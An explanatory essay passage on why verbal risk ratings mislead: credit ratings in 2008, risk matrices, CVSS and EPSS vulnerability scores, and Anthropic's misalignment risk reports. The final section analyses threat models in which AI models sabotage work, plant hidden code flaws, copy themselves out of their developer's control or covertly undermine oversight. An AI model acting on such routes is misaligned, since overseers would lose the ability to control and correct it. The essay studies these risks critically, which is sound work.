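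Suppose a pool holds 100 equal loans, and a tranche fails if 20 or more of them default. If the loans are independent and each has a probability p of defaulting, the tranche fails with probability

P(20 or more defaults) = Σ C(100, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 20 to 100,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k loans out of 100. With p at 10%, the answer is about 0.2%. With p at 15%, it is about 11%. An analyst who puts the default rate at 10% when it is really 15% understates the tranche's risk more than fiftyfold.

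Now suppose a CDO buys 100 such tranches, each from a separate pool, and sells a tranche of its own that fails if 20 or more of the 100 fail.

| Chance that each loan defaults | Chance that a mortgage tranche fails | Chance that the CDO tranche fails |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 15% | 11% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 54% | Practically 100% |

If the loans' default rate doubles, the CDO tranche goes from almost perfectly safe to almost certain to fail. Coval and colleagues concluded that most such securities could have received high ratings only if the agencies were extraordinarily confident in their estimates of default risk and correlation.

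Uncertainty about p should itself lower the rating. If an analyst thinks 10% and 15% are equally likely, the mortgage tranche's chance of failure is the average of 0.2% and 11%, or between 5% and 6%. If she puts only the middle value of 12.5% into the formula, she gets about 2%, because this leaves out her uncertainty.

The loans are not independent either, since a fall in house prices hurts many borrowers at once. Suppose a national housing slump has a 10% chance of happening, and each loan has a 28% chance of defaulting in a slump and an 8% chance otherwise. The average chance of default is still 10%, but the mortgage tranche now fails nearly 10% of the time instead of 0.2%, almost always in a slump. The CDO tranche also fails nearly 10% of the time, so the second round of pooling adds no protection, because the same slump ruins nearly all the mortgage tranches it holds.

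Two bonds with the same probability of default can also differ in when they are likely to default. A bond that defaults only in a depression does so when its owner is probably losing money on other investments too. A rating based on default probability does not distinguish this bond from one that is equally likely to default in good times and bad.

### Predicted and realised defaults

According to S&P's records, the annual default rate for AAA structured products averaged 0.003% from 1978 to 2007. In 2008 it was 0.53%, more than 150 times as high. These rates count multiple AAA tranches from one deal as a single rating. No AAA company defaulted in 2008 or in any other year since 1981. Among companies rated BBB, eight notches lower, 0.59% defaulted in 2008, so AAA structured products defaulted about as often as BBB companies that year.

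The gap is also large over a longer period. S&P Global puts the five-year default rate at 0.34% for AAA companies, using data from 1981 to 2024, and at 3.49% for AAA structured products, using data from 1976 to 2024. Moody's idealized table gives Aaa a ten-year default rate of 0.01%. The agencies define their ratings differently, and Moody's does not offer the table as a forecast, but different definitions could hardly explain the several-hundredfold gap for structured products.

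Counts of downgrades look even worse than the default rates. *The Credit Rating Crisis* (Benmelech and Dlugosz, 2009) reports that Moody's downgraded 36,346 tranches of structured products in 2007 and 2008, and that nearly a third of these had carried its top rating. A downgrade is not a default, and S&P expects even AAA borrowers to be downgraded under severe stress. But the default rates leave out part of the damage, because an investor whose rules forbid junk bonds may have to sell a downgraded bond at a large loss even if it never misses a payment.

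### Good rankings, different default rates

Among structured products, the ratings ranked risks fairly well even in 2008. The default rate was 0.53% for AAA, 1.26% for BBB, 4.21% for BB, 12.84% for B and about 57% for the lowest group, though some neighbouring notches were out of order. S&P judges its ratings mainly by how well they rank risks. It reports a Gini ratio, which is 100% if the ratings separate defaulters from survivors perfectly and zero if they do no better than chance. For companies in 2024, the one-year Gini ratio was 89.4%, and all but one of the defaulters with a rating at the start of the year were speculative grade.

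Ratings can have a high Gini ratio and still be very poorly calibrated. If the default rate in every grade doubled, the ratio would hardly change, because the defaulters would still be concentrated in the lowest grades. An investor could use the ranking to choose between two companies, but she would need the default rates to decide how much capital to hold against both.

Even the ranking can be wrong when ratings are compared across different types of borrower. In 2008, 1.42% of structured products rated A− defaulted, compared with 0.63% of companies rated BB, which is five notches lower. An investor who used the ratings only to rank these two groups would still have chosen the riskier one.

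*Credit Ratings Across Asset Classes* (Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Hund, 2017) compared default rates, ranking accuracy and rating changes across types of bond, and found substantial differences that persisted over time. An earlier version of the paper had concluded that the agencies rated municipal and sovereign bonds more harshly than corporate bonds, and structured products more generously. The researchers attributed the differences to the agencies' incentives and to differences in the underlying risks.

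Moody's openly kept a separate scale for US states, cities and other municipal borrowers until 2010, when it moved them to its Global Scale. California's rating rose three notches, from Baa1 to A1, with no improvement in the state's finances. Before the change, an investor who assumed a Baa-rated state was as risky as a Baa-rated company would have overestimated the state's risk. Similarly, when an AI company rates both sabotage and weapons risks "very low", the two ratings may not mean the same probability, and there is no equivalent of default records to check them against.

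### Why the top ratings failed

The ratings were wrong even as rankings, so misreading the scale cannot explain the failures, but it helps explain why the errors spread so widely. Capital rules and investment policies treated an AAA mortgage tranche much like any other AAA bond, so banks and funds that had never studied the mortgages bought the tranches.

The largest errors were probably in the models. The agencies had little data on how the riskier new mortgages performed, and even less on how they would perform when house prices fell. In the calculation above, raising the default rate of the loans from 10% to 15% turns a very safe tranche into a dangerous one.

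Moody's also departed from its own method. From 2001 its analysts rated mortgage-backed tranches below Aaa with a tool that did not calculate their expected loss, although Moody's told the public that its ratings addressed expected loss. The tool was meant to reproduce the ratings of an older model that did calculate it. One of the tool's fixed rules set the cushion below a B2 tranche equal to the pool's expected loss. An internal memorandum of January 2007 called this rule "NOT correct" and advised staff to avoid mentioning it. That October a senior manager wrote that a first check showed "our ratings are 4 notches off".

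Commercial pressure also affected the standards. Bond issuers pay the agencies for ratings and can choose the most lenient agency. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the three agencies' combined revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, mostly because of complex products. According to an internal memorandum from March 2004, Moody's "may not be able to compete" for one type of CDO if it kept its existing Aaa standard.

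The next month, a Moody's committee allowed analysts to replace the Aaa limit for that type of CDO with the geometric mean of the limits for Aaa and Aa1, the rating one notch lower. For a ten-year investment, the published table limited expected loss to 0.0055% for Aaa and 0.055% for Aa1. The new limit was therefore

√(0.0055% × 0.055%) ≈ 0.017%,

about three times the published one. Moody's extended the practice to other CDOs by 2005. Many issuers knew, but Moody's made no announcement to the market.

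The committee did have a technical argument that the Aaa limit was far stricter than the historical record of Aaa companies. That was a reason to publish a new table, which Moody's considered and rejected in 2005. By May 2007, Moody's own analysts were adding an extra stress to allow for the looser limit when they rated CDOs that held Aaa tranches of other CDOs. Investors could not make the same adjustment because they did not know about it.

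Still, the looser limit explains little of the collapse. Moody's later estimated the difference at about half a notch. The limit was tiny and changed only threefold, while misjudging the loans can cause a fiftyfold error. Commercial pressure probably did more harm by influencing which assumptions the agencies chose and how slowly they corrected them.

S&P's conduct fits that explanation. According to *Annex 1*, the statement of facts from S&P's 2015 settlement with the Department of Justice, the company slowed the release of a new CDO model in July 2005 after an investment bank complained that S&P would lose business because of it. In February 2007, the staff who monitored existing ratings recommended action on tranches from about 50 mortgage deals. A committee that included people who rated new deals put only 18 tranches, from 11 deals, on public watch for a downgrade. S&P kept rating new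 CDOs under its old criteria until July 2007, when it put 612 classes of mortgage securities on watch. No one knows how many defaults investors would have avoided if they had paid for the ratings instead.

### The agencies' defence

The agencies reply that their ratings were opinions about relative risk and that readers turned them into probabilities. S&P paid $1.375 billion to settle government claims in 2015, and Moody's paid about $864 million in 2017. Both stressed that their settlements contained no finding that they broke the law, and Fortune (2017) reported that Moody's stood behind the integrity of its ratings.

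The defence is partly fair. The agencies did publish warnings about default statistics, and regulators, not the agencies, decided that $100 of BBB securities needed five times as much capital as $100 of AAA. The defence is less convincing from Moody's, which said in 2007 that it intended a symbol to have the same expected loss wherever it appeared on the Global Scale.

S&P argues that similar ratings in different markets should show similar default rates only over several economic cycles, so the claim is very slow to test. After nearly half a century of data, the five-year default rates for AAA companies and AAA structured products still differ tenfold. S&P's stress scenarios provide a quicker test. In the recession that began in late 2007, US output fell by about 4% and unemployment peaked at 10%, which is between S&P's BBB and A scenarios and far milder than the Great Depression. However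 one interprets the ratings, AAA tranches that defaulted in those conditions did not meet the standard S&P published in June 2009.

### Reforms after 2008

Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their rules, including the capital requirements for banks. It also required the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, to make rating agencies adopt procedures for assessing the probability of default, define their symbols clearly and apply each symbol consistently to every type of security. The SEC adopted its main rules in August 2014. They also require agencies to state with each rating that other business activities did not influence it.

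Cornaggia and colleagues concluded that rules requiring ratings to perform comparably across types of bond would be hard to implement. Moody's now adds "(sf)" to its ratings of structured products to warn readers that these ratings may behave differently from others with the same letters, though it still aims for broad equivalence over the long run. An investor who sees the mark knows not to assume that the default rates match, but has to look elsewhere to find out how much they differ.

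After the reforms, fees from issuers were still the agencies' main source of income. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that Dodd-Frank had done little to change this system, and that the Senate panel wanted the SEC to rank the agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. In its settlement, Moody's agreed to keep analysts out of fee negotiations, and sales staff out of rating decisions, for at least five years. Moody's disclosed in its 2023 definitions that most issuers pay it between $1,000 and about $5 million for a rating.

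*The Use of Credit Ratings in the Delegated Management of Fixed Income Assets* finds that contracts between investors and fund managers have referred to credit ratings more often since the financial crisis, continuing a trend from the decade before. One explanation it offers is that sophisticated investors never lost much faith in ratings of the kinds of bonds that had avoided major losses.

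## Risk matrices and software vulnerability scores

Investors can look up how often bonds with a given rating default. Most organisations that rate their own risks have no such records. Many use a risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes axes with three to eight bands each, defined in words or numbers. An assessor chooses a band on each axis, and the cell where they meet has a colour, usually green for acceptable, yellow for "reduce if possible" and red for unacceptable. People use matrices for terrorism, road building and office safety, and the European Union's code of practice for AI companies permits them too.

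### Two risks in the wrong order

Suppose the axes of a risk matrix are probability and severity, each running from 0 to 1 and divided at one third and two thirds, so each risk gets a rank of 1, 2 or 3 on each axis. Many organisations multiply the two ranks.

| | Probability (rank) | Severity (rank) | Product of ranks | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.34 (2) | 0.34 (2) | 4 | 0.116 |
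| Risk B | 0.32 (1) | 0.99 (3) | 3 | 0.317 |

B's expected harm is about 2.7 times A's, but A gets the higher score because both of its numbers are just above a cutoff between ratings, while B's probability is just below a cutoff. Numbering the ratings 1, 2 and 5 would have kept their order but put B ahead by 5 to 4.

The error between these two cells can't be more than threefold, but it can be much larger between other cells. A risk with probability 0.3 and severity 0.6 scores 2. A one-in-a-million chance of the worst outcome scores 3, although its expected harm is about 180,000 times smaller. This is range compression again, because the lowest probability band covers every probability from zero to one in three.

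Published standards can produce the same reversal. Krisper repeats an example based on a US military standard, in which one machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. The first would arguably rate "medium" and the second "high", even though the first spills 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

### Cox's results

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the risk analyst Tony Cox worked out how far such errors can be avoided. He defined the size of a risk as its probability multiplied by its severity, and asked when a matrix ranks risks correctly by size.

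Every risk that a matrix rates red should at least be larger than every risk it rates green. Cox adds that a small rise in probability and severity should not move a risk straight from green to red, and that equal risks should share a colour as far as possible. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains why red and green cells therefore can't share an edge. Risks of equal size lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of cells are horizontal or vertical. If a red cell shared an edge with a green one, the curve through the middle of that edge would run through both cells. Some green points would lie above the curve and some red points below it, so some green risks would be larger than some red ones.

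Only one colouring of a three-by-three matrix meets all of Cox's conditions. The top right cell is red, every cell in the lowest band of either axis is green, and the other three cells are yellow. Even this colouring gets the earlier example wrong, since A is yellow and B is green. A 30% chance of the worst possible outcome is also green.

Cox's second result is that matrices have poor resolution. Typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The fraction depends on the matrix and on how the risks are distributed. For the three-by-three matrix above, if probability and severity are independent and every value is equally likely, one risk is red and the other green in 10 out of 81 pairs, or 12%. Only those pairs are certain to be in the right order. In another 43%, both risks have the same colour,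 so a reader can only guess which is greater. In the remaining pairs, one risk is yellow and the other is red or green, and the order is usually right but not guaranteed.

Real hazards are seldom spread so evenly. Organisations work hardest to prevent their worst accidents, so severe events tend to be rarer than minor ones. Cox showed that a matrix can then do worse than random guessing. Take a two-by-two matrix that divides both probability and severity at 0.5, and rates a risk "low" if both values are below 0.5 and "medium" if only one is. Suppose that probability and severity always add up to 0.75. A risk with severity 0.4 and probability 0.35 rates "low", with an expected harm of 0.14. One with severity 0.6 and probability 0.15 rates "medium", with an expected harm of 0.09. The matrix ranks every such pair in the wrong order, because all the "low" risks have expected harms above 0.125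 and all the "medium" ones fall below it.

That example needs an exact relationship between the two quantities, and the one test on real data found fewer problems. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, placed twelve infections that Canadian patients might catch from blood transfusions in a matrix. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81). Even so, every infection rated "medium" carried a larger calculated risk than every one rated "low". The researchers produced reversals only after adding four invented infections that fitted the trend in the data. The real cases did show range compression, with risks rated "low" differing a thousandfold. Twelve infections are too few to show that reversals are rare, and the severity values were judgements.

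Cox also argued that nobody can allocate money well from a matrix's colours alone, because they leave out what each remedy costs and how much risk it removes. *What's Wrong with Hazard‐Ranking Systems?* (Cox, 2009) points out that better scores would not entirely solve this. Suppose the two highest-ranked safeguards depend on the same untested assumption. A cautious buyer may do better to replace one of them with a lower-ranked safeguard that would still work if the assumption failed, but a list that scores each safeguard separately would lead her to buy the top two.

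### When a matrix is good enough

Defenders of risk matrices say that they are quick to use and prompt discussion. Vatanpour and colleagues don't want to abandon them, because filling one in can make staff discuss what might go wrong and how well prepared they are. This defence holds if the discussion leads staff to examine the risks more closely, but not if they base the decision on the colour of a cell alone.

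Matrices can also screen out minor risks, but only under certain conditions. Cox, quoted in Wolters Kluwer's *What's in a number?* (2018), accepts that they can be very useful when probability and severity rise together. Hazards that are both likely and severe then stand out from those that are neither. Screening works worst when a list mixes frequent nuisances with remote disasters. The colouring must also be consistent, and a review in JPT, a petroleum engineering journal, found inconsistent colouring in most of the papers it examined.

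A risk matrix is much more informative when its bands have stated probabilities. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) describes the likelihood bands in Britain's National Risk Register: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Readers can calculate with this scale because it is anchored to numbers.

When bands grow by a constant factor, the assessor should add the two ranks rather than multiply them. If every band on both axes covers a fivefold range, for example, moving up one band on either axis multiplies the expected harm by about five. Adding the ranks will then always put two risks in the right order if their totals differ by at least two. This method does not quite work for the register, because its impact scale is ordinal and its lowest likelihood band has no lower limit, so a one-in-a-million risk shares that band with a one-in-a-thousand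 risk.

Readers may not notice that each step on a matrix's scale is larger than the last. In two online experiments with 2,699 people, Sutherland and colleagues found that matrices did not always convey risks better than a short text. People understood a matrix better when its bands were labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 instead of 1 to 5.

### A severity score for software flaws

Computer security now has both a rating and a probability for the same hazards. A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) assigns each known one an identifying number. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the security firm VulnCheck had counted 100,222 new entries in 2026 by 13 November, compared with about 48,000 in all of 2025 on another tracker's count. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching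 for flaws with AI. No security team can fix every flaw at once, so each has to choose which to fix first.

Most use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, has maintained it since 2005. Mell, Spring and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Common Vulnerability Scoring System Base Score Equation*, explain how version 3 works. An analyst answers eight questions in words. Four concern how easily an attacker could use the flaw, such as whether the attack works over a network and whether it needs a password. Three concern the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The eighth asks whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. A table turns each answer into a number. If the damage cannot spread, the score is

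6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)] + 8.22 × V × X × P × U,

rounded up to one decimal place. C, I and A are the three losses, each worth 0.56 if total. V, X, P and U describe the attacker's route, the attack's complexity, the privileges needed and whether a user has to help.

For a flaw that anyone can easily exploit over the internet, with total loss on all three counts, the impact part is 5.87, the ease-of-attack part is 3.89, and the score is 9.8. If the attacker has to touch the machine, V falls from 0.85 to 0.2 and the ease-of-attack part falls to 0.91. The score is still 6.8, because the formula adds the two parts. An expected-harm calculation would multiply likelihood by impact, so a harm that became a quarter as likely would count for a quarter as much.

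The specification doesn't explain the constants, or why one version of the formula raises a term to the fifteenth power. They came from curve fitting. In 2014 and 2015 FIRST's experts labelled a set of real flaws with severity levels from "low" to "critical", and hired mathematicians to find an equation that would reproduce the labels. No equation reproduced them exactly, so FIRST allowed an error of 0.5 points. The decimals in a CVSS score therefore come from verbal ratings. Version 4 uses a different scoring method but also measures severity.

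Jonathan Spring and four colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University criticised CVSS in 2018, arguing that too many organisations treated the basic score as a measure of the risk they faced, according to TechTarget's *CERT/CC's Art Manion says CVSS scoring needs to be replaced*. In a 2019 sequel, *Prioritizing Vulnerability Response*, Spring, Hatleback and colleagues objected to turning scores straight into decisions. They reasoned that, because "critical" begins at 9.0 and scores have a 0.5-point error, a flaw that scores 8.9 is about 60% "high" and 40% "critical". They proposed using decision trees instead, in which a team answers questions in words to arrive at an action such as "defer" or "immediate".

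The CVSS formula matches expert judgment better than its origins suggest. Spring himself joined Mell's study, in which twelve of FIRST's experts compared 66 types of flaw that cover 90% of those in the US national database. The researchers looked for the scores closest to CVSS that would agree fully with the experts' combined ranking. CVSS differed from those scores by 0.13 points on average and by no more than 0.40. This answers the complaint that the formula is arbitrary, at least as a summary of what its maintainers think about severity, but it doesn't show whether attackers are interested in the same flaws.

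### Severity mistaken for risk

FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* says that CVSS measures severity, not risk, but it also records that the payment card industry built the scores into its security standard in 2007. The standard requires merchants to show that none of their systems has a flaw scoring 4.0 or more. Cisco Talos' *Less panic patching, more precision* says most security teams still use the scores to set priorities.

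In *99% of critical vulnerabilities are never exploited by anyone*, Heaton (2026) compared the scores of about 400,000 flaws with a list of those that attackers are known to have used. Of the 54,012 flaws that scored 9.0 or higher, 626 (1.2%) were on the list. Of the 1,733 exploited flaws, 188 scored below 7.0, so a company that fixed only flaws scoring 7.0 or higher would have left those 188 open.

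The scores do give some guidance about attacks. About 0.4% of all the flaws in Heaton's collection were on the list, so a "critical" flaw was nearly three times as likely as the average one to be there. But a reader who takes 9.8 out of 10 to mean "almost certain" overestimates the chance of an attack by a factor of more than 80. Heaton used current scores, which analysts tend to revise upwards, so the scores that teams first saw were probably a weaker guide.

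### A probability for the same flaws

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which FIRST also hosts, estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a given flaw within the next 30 days. GitHub (2024), which displays the estimates in its database of flaws, explains that a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile means the flaw has about a 91% chance of being exploited within 30 days and is more likely to be exploited than 95% of other flaws. EPSS therefore reports both a probability and a relative index.

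EPSS began as a simple statistical model. According to Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4*, the first version used only 16 variables so that it could run in a spreadsheet, and its makers began publishing daily scores in January 2021. A machine-learning model with more than 1,000 variables replaced it in 2022. The model learns from records of past attacks which features of a flaw, such as published exploit code, tend to precede exploitation. Jacobs (2025), in *Introducing EPSS Version 4*, reported evidence of attackers exploiting around 12,000 different flaws every month.

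Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* announced the fifth version of EPSS for June 2026. The company tested it with a measure of how well a model ranks exploited flaws above the rest, on which a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing about 0.025. The new version scored 0.633, and the previous one scored 0.514 on the same data. This is a large improvement in ranking, but like the Gini ratio for credit ratings, the measure would not change if someone halved every probability. Calibration matters more to anyone who calculates with the probabilities. Empirical Security says it improved calibration too, but the announcement gives no figures.

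A security team can combine these probabilities with estimates of its own losses. Suppose a hospital's software has two flaws. The first has a severity score of 9.8, a 0.1% chance of exploitation and a cost of $5 million if attackers used it against the hospital. The second has a score of 7.2, a 40% chance and a cost of $1 million. EPSS covers exploitation anywhere, so the hospital also needs the chance that it would be among the victims if a flaw were exploited. If that chance is 1% for both flaws, the expected losses over the month are $50 and $4,000, and the hospital should fix the second flaw first. Multiplying the EPSS probability by the CVSS score would not give an expected loss, because CVSS scores have no fixed relation to dollars.

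### What the outcomes made possible

When EPSS assigns a probability to a newly published flaw, usually nobody has exploited that flaw yet. A probability can therefore be well founded even if the event has no precedent. Attackers have exploited thousands of similar flaws and ignored many more, which gives the model a reference class. EPSS covers more than 318,000 flaws and gets a new set of outcomes every 30 days, whereas testing an estimate of catastrophic risk could take decades of AI model releases.

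EPSS's developers had frequent outcomes to work with, and they also chose a defined event and a fixed period. They could then use the outcomes to fit their probabilities and find out when the probabilities were wrong. Frequent outcomes alone were not enough, since rating agencies had decades of defaults and still declined to attach probabilities to their letter ratings. The first version of EPSS used only 16 variables, which suggests that the data mattered more than sophisticated modelling.

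In 2019 Spring and colleagues argued that numerical measures are more useful when data exist and people agree on how to measure, and that neither was true of software flaws. Data are now available, but agreement is still incomplete. VulnCheck estimates that attackers exploit about 1.4% of flaws, and Cornelißen notes that this share has stayed steady while the number of flaws has doubled. Zero Day Clock, a public scoreboard, keeps its counts of published and exploited flaws separate. One reason is that the number of published flaws has grown partly because more organisations are now allowed to register them, which doesn't affect how many flaws attackers exploit.

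The count of exploited flaws also depends on who is looking for attacks. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, describes decoy copies of a medical records program that VulnCheck set up in seven countries. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks on eight flaws, none of which were in the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. A model trained on that catalogue would have treated all eight as unexploited. So even here the ground truth includes only the attacks that someone noticed, and a model may assign too low a probability to a flaw in a product that nobody monitors.

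Attackers may also change their habits as they adopt AI, which would make past attacks a poorer guide to future ones. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reported in July that this change had hardly begun and that AI was helping the people who look for flaws more than those who exploit them. If attackers' habits do change, the makers of EPSS should see the errors in its predictions within a month or two and can retrain the model.

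They would get no such warning about the worst attacks. EPSS gives the chance that someone will exploit a flaw, not the chance that the attack will shut down hospitals across a country. Attacks on that scale are so rare that a month of data will usually contain none. A security team that wants a probability for one therefore has to rely mostly on judgement.

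## Anthropic's risk reports and the meaning of "very low"

Anthropic also has to rely on judgement to rate catastrophic risks, and it reports the ratings in words. Its longest series of ratings concerns misalignment, which here means the risk that a model acting against its developer's intentions makes a later catastrophe more likely. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) gave the first rating in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, published in October 2025 as practice for reports that company policy might later require. They did not try to show that the risk was below any particular level.

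| Report | Main models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased "Model 2" | Low |

The August report is the latest full one. Anthropic said in February that it expected to publish one every three to six months, so the next should appear by February 2027.

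Anthropic changed its definition of the risk between February and April, although the similar wording of the two ratings suggests that it measured the same thing. In February, Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 counted harm from models that make "innocent mistakes" in high-stakes situations, as well as from models with dangerous goals. In April, Anthropic excluded "honest mistakes" and replaced "catastrophic outcomes" with "harmful outcomes". The first change narrowed the definition and the second broadened it, so a model as dangerous as Opus 4.6 could have been assessed as riskier or less risky in April. Anthropic may have allowed for this when it wrote "higher than for previous models", but readers can't do so from the two labels alone.

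### Looking for numbers behind the words

Anthropic (2026) says on its policy page that its Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models", but the ratings themselves are not quantified. thezvi, who read all 186 pages of the August report, found no strict definition separating "very low", "low" and "medium", and called the resulting conclusion "kind of vibey".

Anthropic has also used "low" in two senses. The February table in its *Risk Report* (2026) rated three of the four threats "very low", but the text just below the table described the risks from all four as "low", so "low" included "very low". In August, "low" was the next level up. This can confuse readers, as the ratings for automated research show. The February table rated that risk "very low", and thezvi gives the August rating as "low", with less confidence than before. Yet in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*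 (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is wrote that this rating "stays at" low, and counted only two of the four threats as having moved up.

Anthropic came closest to a definition in February, when it described two reference cases for sabotage. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks, and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, Anthropic would call serious sabotage "very unlikely". If models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight, Anthropic would call serious sabotage "highly plausible". Like S&P's stress scenarios for credit ratings, these cases link a word to circumstances without giving a probability. Opus 4.6 fell somewhere between the two cases. It could do many tasks that take a specialist hours, though not fully reliably, and Anthropic sometimes used it without a human operator.

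The February reports contain some numbers, but they are easy to misread. In a footnote, Anthropic gave an example of the kind of sabotage it prioritised, which would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by 50% or more relative to its current level. The footnote doesn't give the current level. A 50% rise would add half a percentage point if that level is 1%, and ten points if it is 20%.

Anthropic also had an earlier model, Opus 4.5, score each of Opus 4.6's training tasks from 0 to 100, to check its belief that the tasks gave Opus 4.6 little reason to seek power. No task scored above 18. The instructions called the score a "likelihood", but they defined 0 as "no concern at all" and 100 as "highly concerning". A score of 18 is therefore a relative index of concern, and the word "likelihood" could mislead readers into taking it as an 18% chance.

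The August report has real probabilities in its section on novel biological weapons. According to thezvi, Anthropic split the threat into three steps. It gave each well-resourced group a 1–10% chance of trying to make a weapon much worse than COVID-19, and each attempt a 1–10% chance of success. If an attempt succeeded, it put the chance of the weapon's use at 5–20% per decade. For a single group, the lowest and highest products are

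0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000, and

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.002, or 1 in 500.

thezvi had asked how many groups Anthropic was counting. The totals thezvi quotes range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. Both ends of that range are ten times the product for one group, which is consistent with about ten such groups.

In the same section, Anthropic calculated expected harm, noting that a 1% annual chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 could imply expected damages of hundreds of billions of dollars. It thought a novel weapon could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19. At the top of its range, about 0.2% a year, the expected damage would therefore be about twice that of the COVID-19 example. At the bottom, it would be 1/400 of the figure at the top. These figures describe the threat in general, and Anthropic went back to the word "low" for the risk from its own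 models.

### Marginal and absolute risk

Anthropic commits to assessing two levels of risk for each threat. Marginal risk is the risk its own systems add to the risks from other developers' systems. Absolute risk is the total risk the industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Marginal and absolute risk can be very different. Suppose five companies sell models that are equally useful to someone building a weapon, and the chance of an attack is 2% as long as at least one of the models is on sale. If any one company withdrew its model, the chance would still be 2%, so each company could truthfully report a marginal risk of zero even though the absolute risk is 2%. The marginal figure is the one an employee needs when deciding whether her company should stop selling, but a legislator writing rules for all five needs the absolute risk.

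The February summary table gives one overall rating for each threat, with no indication of whether it describes absolute or marginal risk. The distinction also affects how readers should judge the company's goals. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets out what the industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risks "reliably low", which is an aim for absolute risk. A company's marginal risk can be low even if the industry is far from meeting that aim.

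### The August formula

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) set out its misalignment argument as a formal model. It defined the risk as the total expected catastrophic harm from misaligned computations in Mythos 5 and Model 2, minus the harm that safeguards prevent. A computation is misaligned if it could affect the model's output and if a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to behave.

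Anthropic dealt separately with two parts of this total. One is harm through any route outside its list of eight, which includes planting hidden flaws in code and a model copying itself out of the company's control. The other is harm from misalignment that a person or an AI has engineered on purpose. It divided the rest into three kinds of misalignment and broke each into three factors:

probability that it occurs × expected harm if it occurs × share of the harm left unmitigated.

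Anthropic then argued for a verbal rating of most of the factors.

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Harm if it occurs | Share unmitigated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known: Anthropic has reason to think it exists | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive: it would appear across many kinds of input | Very low | No rating | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent: it appears only in particular circumstances | Low for probability and harm together | (see left) | Low |

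As thezvi says, the formula is true by definition, but it still helps critics say which factor they dispute. Readers will have trouble multiplying the factors, though, when they are rated in words such as "very low".

Suppose "low" can mean anything from 1% to 20%, with harm measured as a share of the worst possible catastrophe. A product of three "lows" then runs from

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001% to 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%.

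Each word covers a twentyfold range, so the product of the three covers an 8,000-fold range. For the board member considering a $10 million safeguard against a $10 billion catastrophe, the expected loss could be anywhere from $10,000 to $80 million. The row for known misalignment has one "high" and two "lows", so if "high" means close to 100%, the product for that row is between 0.01% and 4%.

The three factors are unlikely to all be at the same end of their ranges. If the board member assumes that they are independent and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1% and 20% on a logarithmic scale, the product of three "lows" has a 90% chance of being between about 0.0007% and 0.11%, with an average of about 0.026%. The average is below her break-even point of 0.1%, so she could decline the safeguard, but she would be relying on ranges she made up herself.

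She would also be wrong to treat the factors as independent. Much of Anthropic's case depends on its first claim, that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine the company's oversight on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that several other claims fail if this one is false. thezvi similarly argues that if pervasive misalignment exists, Anthropic has failed to detect it and so probably hasn't mitigated it either.

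An example shows how much this can matter. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the models have covert capabilities. If they do, the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% and safeguards miss 90% of the harm. If they don't, the figures are 1% and 10%. The chance of hidden misalignment, multiplied by the share of harm that gets through, is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.01 × 0.1 ≈ 1%.

An assessor who averaged each factor separately would get 1.95% for the chance of misalignment and 14% for the share of harm that gets through. Their product is 0.27%, which is nearly four times too low. The formula is correct, but the last factor must be the share of harm that gets through in the cases where misalignment has occurred, which here is about 51%.

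Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment "low", but thought its arguments probably supported "very low" for the overall risk. As thezvi points out, the total must be at least "low", because a sum of harms cannot be smaller than any one of them. Both ratings can be right only if Anthropic used "low" loosely in one of them.

### Rising risk under the same label

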